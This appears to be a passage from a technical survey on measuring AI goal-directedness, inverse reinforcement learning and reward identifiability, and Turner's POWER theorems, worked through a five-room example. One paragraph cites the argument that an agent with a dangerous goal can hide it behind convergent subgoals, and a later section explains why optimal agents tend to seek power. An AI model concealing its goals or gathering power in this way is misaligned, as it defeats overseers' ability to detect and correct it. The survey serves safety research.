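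The wall-follower illustrates their doubt. The test classed it as a device when the only candidate goals were the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues mention that someone might say it wants to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the candidates. A general goal of avoiding walls would rate many moves equally and so would predict the path badly. A goal that rewarded this exact path would predict it perfectly, and only a low weight could keep it from beating the device explanations. The test still gives a clear answer to the narrower question of whether these goals, with these weights, predict better than these devices. Orseau and colleagues call this a relative definition of agency, and they expect the answer to vary with the observer's background knowledge.

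### Uniform reward sampling

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, apply a similar idea to whole policies. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. Uniform reward sampling draws a random number between −1 and 1 as the reward for every transition in an MDP and then takes an optimal policy for those rewards. Uniform policy sampling ignores rewards and picks any deterministic policy with equal probability. The score of a policy π is

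G(π) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) ÷ P(π | uniform policy sampling).

A score of 1 is neutral. A score of 3 means that sampling reward functions uniformly would produce the policy three times as often as choosing a policy at random. Fitting more reward functions raises this score by definition, but a reward function that many policies satisfy equally well adds little, because its contribution is divided among them.

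Calculating G directly is impractical. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million, so random draws would almost never produce the one under study. Xu and Rivera therefore generate many policies, choosing between the two methods by coin toss each time, and train a classifier to predict which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from reward sampling, the score is p ÷ (1 − p) by Bayes' rule. For example, a p of 0.75 gives a score of 3.

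This definition counts complicated reward functions as heavily as simple ones. With a separate reward for every transition, a reward function can make almost any odd behaviour optimal by rewarding each step of it. To avoid explaining policies by such convoluted rewards, Xu and Rivera added a second method, uniform sparsity sampling, which gives random rewards to only some transitions and zero or nearly zero to the rest. Sparse rewards make the goal simpler because there are fewer of them to specify. They should also favour far-sighted policies, since an agent may have to cross many unrewarded states to reach a reward. Dividing a policy's probability under sparse sampling by its probability under uniform reward sampling then measures how sparse the rewards that fit the policy tend to be.

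Both methods so far count only optimal policies. Xu and Rivera suggest drawing a tolerance at random and then taking a policy whose expected reward is within that tolerance of the optimum. A policy that is almost optimal for many rewards would then also score well.

### The five rooms again

Suppose the agent class for the five-room example consists of agents that never make mistakes and have five equally likely goals, one for each room. The only device is a random mover that chooses every move by a fair coin toss. The agents with rooms 1 to 4 as goals all start with Right, so the agent class gives that move a probability of 0.8, while the random mover gives it 0.5. The probability of "agent" is then 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615.

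| Moves seen so far | Agent class | Random mover | Ratio | P(agent) | Goals that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.615 | Rooms 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Right, Left | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.615 | Rooms 1, 2 |
| Right, Left, Left | 0.2 | 0.125 | 1.6 | 0.615 | Room 1 |
| Left | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.286 | Room 5 |

The second and third moves show which goal the agent would have, but they don't change the probability that the system is an agent. Among agents that have gone Right, half want a room on one side of the hallway and half want a room on the other, so the agent class predicts the second move no better than a coin toss does. The same is true of the third move. Over these two moves, the probability that the system is an agent that wants room 1 rises from 0.154 to 0.615, and the combined probability of the other three goals falls by the same amount.

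Uniform reward sampling gives the same ratio. If each room gets an independent random reward, each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an optimal policy ends in room 1 with probability 0.2. Choosing blindly among the eight sequences leads to room 1 with probability 0.125, and 0.2 ÷ 0.125 = 1.6. Every policy scores 1.6 if it starts with Right and 0.4 if it starts with Left.

The ratio also has a simple relation to the best-fit scores. Because these agents never make mistakes, a goal that doesn't fit contributes nothing, and

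log₂(ratio) = bits for the best-fitting goals + log₂(their total weight).

After Right alone, four goals tie at 1 bit with a total weight of 0.8, which gives 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits. After the full path, one goal has 3 bits and a weight of 0.2, which gives 3 − 2.32 = 0.68 bits. The scores are equal because the better fit adds 2 bits and the narrower choice of goal subtracts 2 more.

### Where the two kinds of score disagree

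| Policy | Highest MEG | Sampling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always Right, Left, Left (room 1) | 3 bits | 1.6 |
| Right, then two coin tosses | 1 bit | 1.6 on any route |
| Left, then anything (room 5) | 1 bit | 0.4 |

MEG gives the highest score to the policy that always goes to room 1 and equal scores to the other two. The sampling ratio gives the first two policies equal scores and the third a much lower one. An agent that wants room 5 and goes straight there has chosen perfectly, but the Bayesian test classifies it as probably a device, because only one goal in five would take an agent there, while tossing coins would take it there half the time.

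With unequal weights, the two kinds of score can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the observer gives room 1 a weight of 0.05, room 5 a weight of 0.35 and the other rooms 0.2 each. The path to room 1 then has a ratio of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and the path to room 5 has a ratio of 0.35 × 2 = 0.7. MEG still scores the path to room 1 higher, at 3 bits against 1 bit. A summed score is therefore lower for a system that seems to pursue a goal the observer thought unlikely, while a plain maximum is unaffected. This protects the summed score against contrived goals, but it also lowers the score of a system that really does pursue a goal nobody expected.

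More observation can overcome the discount. After two runs to room 1 the ratio is 0.05 × 64 = 3.2, and after two runs to room 5 it is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, so the ratio now ranks the rooms in the same order as MEG. This happens only because the random mover tosses new coins on every run. A device that picked one route at random and kept to it would return to room 1 as reliably as an agent with that goal, and the ratio would stay at 0.4 however many runs were observed. The random policies in Xu and Rivera's definition behave this way, since each has one fixed action per state. Repeated runs to the same room are therefore further evidence of a goal only if the alternative policy chooses at random again on each run.

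### Ten thousand small worlds

Xu and Rivera tested their score on 10,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.9, so each step's reward counts nine tenths as much as the one before. Taking the same action in the same state always had the same result, and every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. For half of the MDPs, they computed an optimal policy for random rewards, and for the other half they chose a policy at random. They then trained two kinds of classifier, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to tell the two groups apart.

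The most useful feature was whether the policy stays in a self-loop, followed by the number of states within one step of those it visits, and then the number of steps before it enters a loop. Optimal policies tended to have fewer self-loops and more neighbouring states. Combining features improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

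Xu and Rivera connect these features with POWER, a measure by Turner and colleagues of how much an agent could typically achieve from a state, and take the result as a sign that the score tracks power-seeking. The self-loops may have a more ordinary explanation. A random policy chooses among four actions, at least one of which leaves it in the same state, so it stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average. An optimal policy stops only where stopping is at least as good as any other action. A classifier can therefore distinguish the two fairly well by counting pointless stops. The score also rises with the number of reward functions a policy suits, so its link with keeping options open is partly built in.

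These features make the estimate coarser than the definition, because the classifier gives the same score to every policy with the same counts, though some of these policies may suit far more reward functions than others. Giving the classifier the whole policy and the map of the MDP would in theory solve this, but Xu and Rivera found that simple classifiers couldn't make good use of the raw information.

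The score also works only if the environment has some structure. When the researchers made the result of each action random and solved one MDP for 10,000 different reward functions, no optimal policy appeared more than about three times. Sampling reward functions uniformly is then much like choosing policies at random, so no policy can stand out. Results were similar, though slightly weaker, when each action always led to the same randomly chosen state.

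In these small worlds, the classifiers could distinguish sparse-reward policies from random ones, but not reliably from policies for uniform rewards. The sparse-reward and uniform-reward policies may have been too similar, because the number of rewarded transitions in the sparse case was random, anywhere from one to all of them, so on average about half still carried a reward.

### The taxi experiments

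Xu and Rivera also used Taxi, a standard test game in which a taxi must take a passenger to the right place. A delivery earns 20 points, an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10, and every other step loses 1. Because the game has 500 states, they stopped looking for exactly optimal policies and instead trained policies on random rewards, 50 with rewards in every state and 50 with rewards in about one state in a hundred. Graph neural networks, which can take account of how states connect, learned to tell the two groups apart with low error.

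It was less clear what the classifiers had learned. In an earlier round of the experiments, where "sparse" meant rewards only in final states, they rated policies trained on Taxi's own reward as closer to the sparse group. This makes sense because Taxi gives a positive reward only for a delivery. But the rating began to fall once a policy had trained for more than about 10,000 episodes, although more training should not make a policy less directed at delivering the passenger. The classifiers had learned from policies trained for only 1,000 episodes, so they may have been picking up signs of how long a policy had trained.

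In the later experiments, the rating no longer changed much with training, but the classifiers now put the Taxi policies firmly in the group with rewards everywhere. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas an agent with random rewards attached to states can return to a state and collect its reward repeatedly.

As a harder test, the researchers altered trained policies so that the taxi moved in half of the states where it had stayed still. The classifiers placed these policies in the group with rewards everywhere even more firmly than they had placed the originals, although the new moves were not chosen to serve any goal. Next the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops that no long-term goal could explain, and the scores hardly changed. Finally they swapped each action with its neighbour in the game's numbering,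 which reverses every direction of travel but leaves a stationary taxi stationary. The score stayed the same, even though the taxi now drove the wrong way everywhere.

Xu and Rivera take this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring how often a policy stays in one place, and they call the Taxi results inconclusive. The classifiers' failure to estimate the score doesn't refute its definition. But someone who has only a classifier's output can't tell whether it reflects the sum over reward functions or some feature that was correlated with that sum in training.

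Xu and Rivera's experiment with language models was further from the definition. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal from either every token (a word or part of a word) or one random token per text, as an analogy to dense and sparse rewards. A classifier using the models' internal activations could also rank models trained on a different set of problems. It ranked one-token training highest, followed by ten-token training and then every-token training. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this treats sparsity as if it were goal-directedness. Their objection seems right for this experiment, which shows that training leaves a detectable trace but doesn't include a set of goals over which to add up the fit.

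### Measuring degree first and the goal second

If a score can stay the same once the goal is known, a researcher might first measure how goal-directed an agent is and then look for its goal. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals*, an online post, proposes something close to this for intelligence. It argues that judging an agent by one fixed goal is a mistake. For example, a machine that fills the universe with paperclips should not be considered stupid because it makes few staples. The same concern applies to tests with an assigned goal. Arghal and colleagues measured the share of a language model's moves that were optimal for reaching a goal square, and found that it fell as the grids became larger and more cluttered. A low share could mean that the model is bad at reaching the square or that it is good at pursuing something else.

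The post suggests measuring how far an agent tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, the means that serve almost any end. A paperclip maker and a staple maker with equally good minds would both capture the energy of stars and spread through space. They would behave much alike for most of their history, until one started producing paperclips and the other staples. The post therefore proposes grouping equally effective agents of the same general design, then checking whether something like a utility function can describe the remaining differences in their behaviour. This method doesn't assume that the system stores a goal explicitly. A mouse's brain, for example, may store estimates of how good various situations are without storing any final goal.

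The post illustrates the last step with an agent that assigns a value to every state and always moves towards the highest value it can reach. In the five-room example, the hallway's value must then equal the highest value among rooms 1 to 4. Changing room 2's value and updating the hallway's value to match gives another competent agent with a different aim. Raising only the hallway's value gives an agent that may leave a room it likes for a hallway that leads to nothing better. Only the five room values can vary freely without making the agent less competent, so they look like the agent's goal.

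The post acknowledges that the two measurements are not fully independent. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would gather no resources, so it would seem unintelligent however skilfully it pursued that goal. A very impatient agent would also seem less intelligent than a patient one, because it would not wait to build up resources. The agent that wants room 5 has a smaller version of the same problem, because its first move gives up four of the five rooms. Grouping agents by their success at gathering resources will therefore put some competent agents with unusual goals among the incompetent.

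A commenter raised a different objection: convergent means exist only in tasks with several steps, but an agent can also show intelligence by answering a single question. The author accepted that one-step cases might need a more general measure but thought that the important cases, such as inventing new technology, take many steps. In the five rooms, the last move, a choice between rooms 1 and 2, is a one-step task. Neither room is a means to anything, so the move provides no evidence of competence unless we know the goal.

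The goal may also stay hidden for a long time. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* points out that agents with different aims may pursue the same means and think about them in similar ways. An agent with a dangerous goal could then get most of the way to achieving it while thinking and acting almost entirely like a harmless one. The degree of goal-directedness can be measured from this shared behaviour, so that measurement can be complete and accurate before there is any evidence of which goal the agent has.

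## Finding all the rewards a policy is near-optimal for

Knowing how goal-directed a policy is does not tell observers which goals it might have. To list those goals, they need a class of reward functions to search, a tolerance for regret, and a way to check each reward function against the policy. The reward functions that pass form the policy's candidate set. This set is usually infinite, but many of its members express the same goal in different units. Others fit everything the agent has done so far but reward different behavior in a new environment, such as going to opposite ends of an unfamiliar building.

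### Inequalities for an optimal policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy π is optimal in a finite MDP. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let γ be the discount factor. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, and P_a the matrix when it takes action a in every state. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under π, so the list of state values V satisfies V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

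A policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would lead, on average, to more valuable states. The current state's reward plays no part in this comparison, because the agent gets it whichever action it takes. The condition, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

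An observer who knows the world and the policy can calculate everything here except R. Each row is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, with one row for each alternative action in each state. A world with 10 states and 4 actions gives 30 inequalities.

In the five-room example, take a policy that goes Right first and Left at every later choice, and write u1 to u5 for the utilities of the rooms. The agent has a real choice in four places, so there are four inequalities:

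- At the start, u1 ≥ u5.
- In the hallway, u1 ≥ u3, because turning the other way and then going Left leads to room 3.
- Between rooms 1 and 2, u1 ≥ u2.
- Between rooms 3 and 4, u3 ≥ u4.

The last inequality concerns a place the agent never visits. Someone who has only watched the agent walk to room 1 doesn't know what it would do in that unvisited place, and should require u1 ≥ u4 instead. If the utilities are independent random numbers from 0 to 1, 10% of lists satisfy all four original inequalities, while 20% make the observed walk optimal.

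Every inequality has zero on its right-hand side, so the solutions form a cone. Multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution. "Room 1 only" and "any open room" both make the walk to room 1 optimal, and so does their sum, (2, 1, 1, 1, 0). The cone always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere.

No amount of observation can rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh point out that an agent that cares about nothing may act exactly like an agent with a real goal. A method guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore sometimes mistake a real goal for indifference. They require a method to recover the reward function only if it isn't constant. They also limit each reward to a fixed range, which cuts the cone down to a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides.

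Ng and Russell called having many solutions "degeneracy". They proposed choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from worse ones, which a linear program can find. If utilities must lie between 0 and 1, the list that puts room 1 furthest ahead of the next-best room is "room 1 only", so this rule favours narrow goals, as taking the highest MEG does. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) describe one method that looks for rewards likely to carry over to new environments and another that selects rewards that make the observed behaviour most probable. Their own method, for rewards that vary over time, selects the reward function that changes least often. They report no general agreement on which reward function to choose. Under any of these rules, a reader who saw only the chosen reward function would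 not know that others also fit the policy.

### Allowing some regret

To get the candidate set at a tolerance ε, compare the policy with every alternative policy π′:

V_R(π′) − V_R(π) < ε for every π′.

These inequalities are still linear in the rewards, so the average of two candidates is also a candidate. But the set is no longer a cone. Regret depends on the scale of the rewards, so shrinking a reward function far enough makes any policy near-optimal. In the five rooms, every policy is near-optimal at a tolerance of 0.1 if the five rewards are all within 0.05 of one another.

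A policy has to be compared with whole alternative policies, not one step at a time, because small losses can add up along a path. Suppose each of the four one-step inequalities were loosened by 0.1. The utilities 0.75, 0, 0.84, 0.93 and 0 would pass that test, since room 3 is worth only 0.09 more than room 1, and room 4 only 0.09 more than room 3. Yet an agent that ends in room 1 has a regret of 0.18. Comparing whole policies doesn't require writing out an inequality for each one. For a given reward function, solving the MDP once gives the highest achievable return, and with it the regret.

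### Checking one reward function at a time

Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that inverse reinforcement learning should aim to find all the reward functions that make a policy optimal, which they called the feasible reward set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, argue that this target is too strict. In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward function gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 0, 1 and 0. The feasible set excludes both, although the first makes the muffin nearly optimal and the second does not. They measure incompatibility by regret, the reward lost by taking the muffin instead of the cake, which is 0.01 under the first function and 1 under the second.

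A third reward function, with 0.99 for the muffin, 0 for the cake and 1 for the soup, also has a regret of 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues consider this tie correct, because choosing the muffin reveals nothing about cake or soup. The tie also means that a tolerance admits goals that favour the cake or the soup, even though the person chose the muffin.

Regret also has a statistical advantage, because it is less sensitive to rare choices that an observer might miss. Suppose a one-step task has a million equally likely starting states and two actions. The first action earns the same unknown reward θ, between 0 and 1, in every state, and the second earns nothing. A policy that always takes the first action is optimal for every possible θ. If it takes the second action in just one state, it is optimal only for θ = 0, since that choice is a mistake for any larger θ. An observer would have to check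 every state to know which feasible set is right. Lazzati and colleagues use a similar example to prove that learning the feasible set can take at least one observation per state, even in worlds with a simple linear structure. But when θ is 1, the single exception lowers the policy's average reward by only a millionth of a point, so its regret hardly changes.

They therefore replace listing all the rewards with a yes-or-no test. Their algorithm first explores the world without any reward function, learning enough to plan for any it is given later. Given a reward function, it estimates the best possible return by planning and the policy's return by averaging over recorded runs. It accepts the reward function if the difference is below a threshold. If the estimates could be wrong by 0.02, raising the threshold by 0.02 ensures that the test accepts every reward function the policy is near-optimal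 for, while lowering it by 0.02 ensures that it rejects all the others.

The exploration is essential because more recordings of the same agent would never show where its untried actions lead. Suppose an agent always takes the first of two actions, and nobody has ever seen the second. The agent may have no regret if the second action leads to the same place, but its regret may be 1 if that action leads somewhere with a reward of 1. For such cases, Lazzati and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest regret consistent with what is known about the world. An observer who reports a candidate set without knowing where the agent's other actions lead should report both values.

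### Differences that leave the ranking unchanged

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. Representational unidentifiability arises because a constant reward function makes every policy optimal, and because changing a reward function's unit or zero point leaves the optimal policies the same. For example, giving four states the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 leads to the same optimal policies as giving them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, in every environment with those states. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions differ by more than unit and zero point but both make the observed policy optimal. Watching the agent in other environments can reduce it. Amin and Singh remove differences of unit and zero point by rescaling each non-constant reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1.

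When rewards depend on transitions, potential shaping is another harmless change. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the five rooms, the agent could gain 0.5 for entering the hallway and lose 0.5 when it leaves. The gain and loss cancel on every route, so all policies keep their returns. Similarly, if an agent gains a point for each key it picks up, and loses it when it uses the key or the episode ends, the ranking of policies is the same as if keys gave no reward (ignoring discounting). A candidate reward function that rewards picking up keys therefore need not describe an agent that values them.

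Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given world exactly when they differ by at most a positive scale factor, potential shaping, and a change that moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the action's expected reward. For example, suppose the only way into two rooms is a lift that stops at each half the time. The lift ride is worth 0.5 on average whether the rooms' rewards are 0.5 and 0.5 or 1,001 and −1,000, so the two reward functions rank policies identically.

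This third change is harmless only while the lift's odds stay the same. If the lift starts stopping at the first room 51% of the time, the ride is still worth 0.5 under the even rewards but about 20.5 under the extreme ones, or about −19.5 if the extreme rewards are swapped. An agent that mildly favoured the lift before might now cross the building to reach it or take a long detour to avoid it.

Two reward functions can also share their optimal policies while ranking the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate show how to construct all such reward functions by choosing any value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and every other action falls short by any amount. These differences don't matter for copying the agent in the same world, but they do matter for predicting what it would do if its favourite option disappeared.

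### What noisy choices reveal

An agent that sometimes chooses a worse option can reveal more about its goal than one that never does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. These agents take every action with some probability and choose better actions more often, in the same way as the predictions behind MEG. For such a policy, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward function that could have produced it:

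reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state after taking a in s).

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state, and each choice of v gives exactly one reward function. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the 10 values of v remain free. A noisy policy gives equations for the rewards, while a perfectly optimal one gives only inequalities.

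Suppose an agent of this kind, standing between rooms 1 and 2, chooses room 1 in 73% of trials. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so room 1 is worth about λ more than room 2. A perfect optimiser would always choose room 1, whatever the size of the gap.

The same reasoning narrows down the rewards that fit the coin-tossing policy much more than regret does. If the agent goes Right 99.9% of the time and then tosses fair coins, rooms 1 to 4 must be equally good and room 5 must be worse by several times λ. This rules out the graded list 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0, which a regret test with a tolerance of 0.1 would accept.

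The choice of v does not affect how the reward function ranks policies in the same world. Skalse and Abate confirm that these noisy policies determine the reward function except for potential shaping and the lift-like changes, while optimal policies usually do not determine even the ranking.

This precision depends on the agent making mistakes in the way the model assumes. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of λ doesn't change the inferred ranking, since it only rescales the rewards, but that any other error in the model can make the ranking wrong. An agent that turns at random one time in ten, regardless of the stakes, doesn't fit the model. A similar model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for more kinds of error if the observer only needs the optimal policies. It identifies them correctly as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. For a trained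 system whose errors come from habit or a flaw in training, it is safer to report the broader set of reward functions for which its policy is near-optimal.

### The share of sampled rewards that fit

An infinite candidate set can't be listed, so a report has to summarise its size. One summary is the share of randomly drawn reward functions for which the policy is near-optimal. If the five utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, ending in room 1 is optimal for 20% of draws, as it was under uniform reward sampling.

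To find the share at a tolerance of 0.1, let x be the utility of room 1. The other four rooms must all be worth less than x + 0.1, which has probability (x + 0.1)⁴, or 1 once x exceeds 0.9. Averaging over x gives

share = (integral of (x + 0.1)⁴ from 0 to 0.9) + 0.1 = (1 − 0.1⁵)/5 + 0.1 ≈ 0.30.

Ending in room 1 is therefore within 0.1 of optimal for 30% of draws. A tolerance of 0.2 would raise this to 40%, so the percentage can depend as much on the tolerance as on the behaviour.

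The choice of scale can also change the share. If the observer first rescales each list so that its worst room is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, the share at a tolerance of 0.1 falls to 26%. Room 1 is the best room in 20% of the lists. It is one of the three middle rooms in another 60%, and a middle room is worth more than 0.9 one time in ten, which adds 6 percentage points.

The policy that always ends in room 5 is exactly optimal for 20% of draws and within 0.1 of optimal for 30%. These shares are the same as for always ending in room 1, although MEG and the sampling ratio both distinguish the two policies. The policy that goes Right and then tosses coins is exactly optimal for essentially no draws and within 0.1 of optimal for about 2%, because it does well only if the average reward of the four open rooms is close to the reward of the best room. A small share therefore doesn't imply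 that a policy pursues a goal especially well.

The share also doesn't show how the candidate lists differ. All the lists for which ending in room 1 is optimal put room 1 first, but they differ in which room comes second. If someone locked room 1, each of the other four rooms would be optimal for a quarter of these lists.

In large worlds, random sampling may find no reward functions that fit the policy. If none of 1,000 sampled functions fits, the true share that fit could still be about 0.3%, and those functions may have nothing else in common.

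### Entropy and distance

Another way to report ambiguity is the entropy of the observer's probabilities over goals. It is zero if one goal is certain and log₂(n) bits if n goals are equally likely. With five equally likely single-room goals, the observer starts with 2.3 bits of uncertainty. 2 bits remain after the agent goes Right, 1 bit after the second move, and none after the third. The entropy therefore reflects the observer's progress in identifying the goal over the last two moves, which the summed score does not.

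The result is very different if each room can be either satisfactory or not, giving 31 possible goals with at least one satisfactory room. Suppose all 31 are equally likely at first and an agent chooses evenly among the rooms that satisfy it. One walk to room 1 then reduces the entropy only from 5.0 bits to 3.9, and "room 1 only" has a probability of 16%. Repeated walks to room 1 would make that goal more probable, but only if an agent with several satisfactory rooms chooses again each time.

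The absolute entropy of continuous utilities depends on their units. Measuring the five utilities from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 adds 33 bits without changing anything about the agent. The reduction in entropy doesn't depend on the units. If all draws are equally likely beforehand and the observer only discards those that don't fit, the reduction is −log₂(share), which is 2.3 bits for a share of 20% and 1.7 bits for 30%. In that case, the entropy adds no information beyond the share.

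Entropy also doesn't measure how different the goals are. Two equally likely goals give 1 bit whether they differ over a shade of paint or over what happens to everyone in the building. A distance between reward functions can capture this difference. Skalse and Abate measure the ambiguity of a set of reward functions by its diameter, the greatest distance between any two members.

Skalse and Abate compare reward functions using a family of measures called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". A STARC measure removes potential shaping and the lift-like changes, rescales what is left to a standard size, and then measures the distance. This distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and it gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose in the worst case by optimising one in place of the other. Measuring the difference between the raw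 reward functions would be misleading, because multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

A simple version for the five rooms subtracts the average from each list, rescales the list to length 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. The largest possible value is 1. "Room 1 only" and "any open room" are 0.61 apart. Among pairs for which ending in room 1 is optimal, "rooms 1, 2 or 3" and "rooms 1, 4 or 5" are the furthest apart, at 0.91.

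| Class of goals | Share for which room 1 is optimal | Entropy before and after one walk to room 1 | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite room | 20% | 2.3 bits, then 0 | 0 |
| Any set of satisfactory rooms | 52% | 5.0 bits, then 3.9 | 0.91 |
| Independent utilities from 0 to 1 | 20% | Falls by 2.3 bits | 0.91 |

Only the distance distinguishes the first class, which leaves a single goal, from the third, which leaves infinitely many. Both classes give the same share and the same reduction in entropy. Describing the rooms in more detail would change the figures again. If room 5 had four corners, each with its own independent utility, room 1 would be best in only 12.5% of draws.

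Distance has the opposite weakness to the share, because it depends only on two extreme members, however improbable they are. Any tolerance above zero can raise the distance to its maximum. For example, the lists 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 rank the rooms in opposite orders, but ending in room 1 has a regret of at most 0.05 under both. After rescaling, the lists are 1 apart, the maximum distance. Stretching every list to run from 0 to 1 before applying the tolerance excludes this pair.

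The same sensitivity affects the most discouraging result in Skalse and Abate's paper. For the noisy policies that determine a complete ranking, the diameter is 0 in the world where the observer watched the agent. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the diameter in the new world is 1, the maximum. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any world where actions matter. These results allow every possible reward function, including rewards like the lift's 1,001 and −1,000, and don't account for how likely such rewards are. An observer with good reason to think them rare can still make useful predictions about the new world, but those predictions depend on that prior belief as well as on the agent's behaviour.

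A report can show this dependence by stating the reward class, prior, scale and tolerance, and by naming two plausible candidate rewards that differ as much as possible. For the walk to room 1, a reader learns more about what remains unknown from the candidates "rooms 1, 2 or 3" and "rooms 1, 4 or 5" than from either 20% or 0.91.

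## Why gathering resources and keeping options open suits so many rewards

Many reward functions tend to fit a policy that gathers resources or keeps options open. Money, keys and open hallways are useful for most goals, so securing access to them is a good move under most reward functions. Agents with different goals also act alike while they gather resources, and begin to differ only when they use them.

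### POWER

Philosophers often describe power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turn that idea into a number. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the expected return of the best policy for the reward function R, starting from state s with discount factor γ. Averaging over reward functions from a distribution D gives

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

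The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into a reward per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1. The formula uses the best policy for each reward function, so POWER measures what an agent could achieve from a state once it knew its goal.

In the five-room example only the final room counts, so the core of POWER is the expected utility of the best room the agent can still reach. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n reachable rooms has an average utility of n/(n + 1).

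| Position | Rooms within reach | Expected best utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0.83 |
| Hallway | 4 | 0.80 |
| After turning in the hallway | 2 | 0.67 |
| Any room, including room 5 | 1 | 0.50 |

An agent therefore loses 0.03 on average by going Right and 0.33 by going Left. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so Right is an optimal first move for 80% of draws. The table also shows that an agent uses up its options as it pursues its goal. Once it is in room 1, it has no more POWER than an agent in room 5.

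With 99 open rooms instead of four, Right would be optimal for 99% of draws. Seeing the agent go Right would then rule out only 1% of the possible lists of utilities, giving 0.014 bits of information about its goal, compared with 0.32 bits in the original example. The sampling ratio for that first move would rise from 1.6 to 1.98. So a move that keeps more options open scores higher on this measure of goal-directedness and reveals less about the goal. The same tendency may explain Xu and Rivera's finding that optimal policies for random rewards have fewer self-loops and more reachable states.

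### The symmetry argument

The figure of 80% depends on the distribution. If only room 5 ever has any value, then room 5 has the most POWER and Left is always optimal. Turner and colleagues wanted a sense of "most reward functions" that doesn't depend on choosing a distribution, and they found one by rearranging rewards. In the five rooms, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take any list of utilities that makes Left strictly better than Right, such as 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 for rooms 1 to 5.
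2. Swap the utilities of rooms 1 and 5. The list becomes 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, which makes Right strictly better.
3. Repeating the swap restores the original list, so two different lists that favour Left can't turn into the same list that favours Right.
4. Among all the rearrangements of these five numbers, at least as many therefore favour Right as favour Left.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements an orbit. They compare the result to a vote among the orbit's members in which the larger set of outcomes always gets at least as many votes as the smaller one, whatever the starting numbers. The same reasoning applies to a probability distribution over reward functions if one rearranges which state gets which reward.

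This version shows only that at least half of each orbit favours Right, if ties count as favouring Right. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the result by using several swaps. Room 5 can trade places with room 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each list that favours Left has four partners that favour Right. In general, if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit favours the larger set. In the five-room example n is 4, so the fraction is at least four fifths. For instance, five different numbers have 120 arrangements, of which 24 put the highest number in room 5 and 96 put it in another room.

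The argument counts all rearrangements equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be likelier to specify some of them than others, since designers usually try to choose a good reward function. This matters for predicting what future agents will do. For that purpose, Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish a strong enough claim, and Tarsney proves that many options can't be ranked by power. But an observer who wants to know how many goals fit a move already made needs to count the rearrangements equally.

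### Discounting and the shape of the environment

The theorems apply to finite MDPs in which the agent can see the current state, and they come in two main forms. One holds at every discount rate, but it requires everything the agent could do after the less flexible action to have a counterpart, with the same timing, after the more flexible one. Turner and colleagues describe this kind of symmetry as hard to satisfy.

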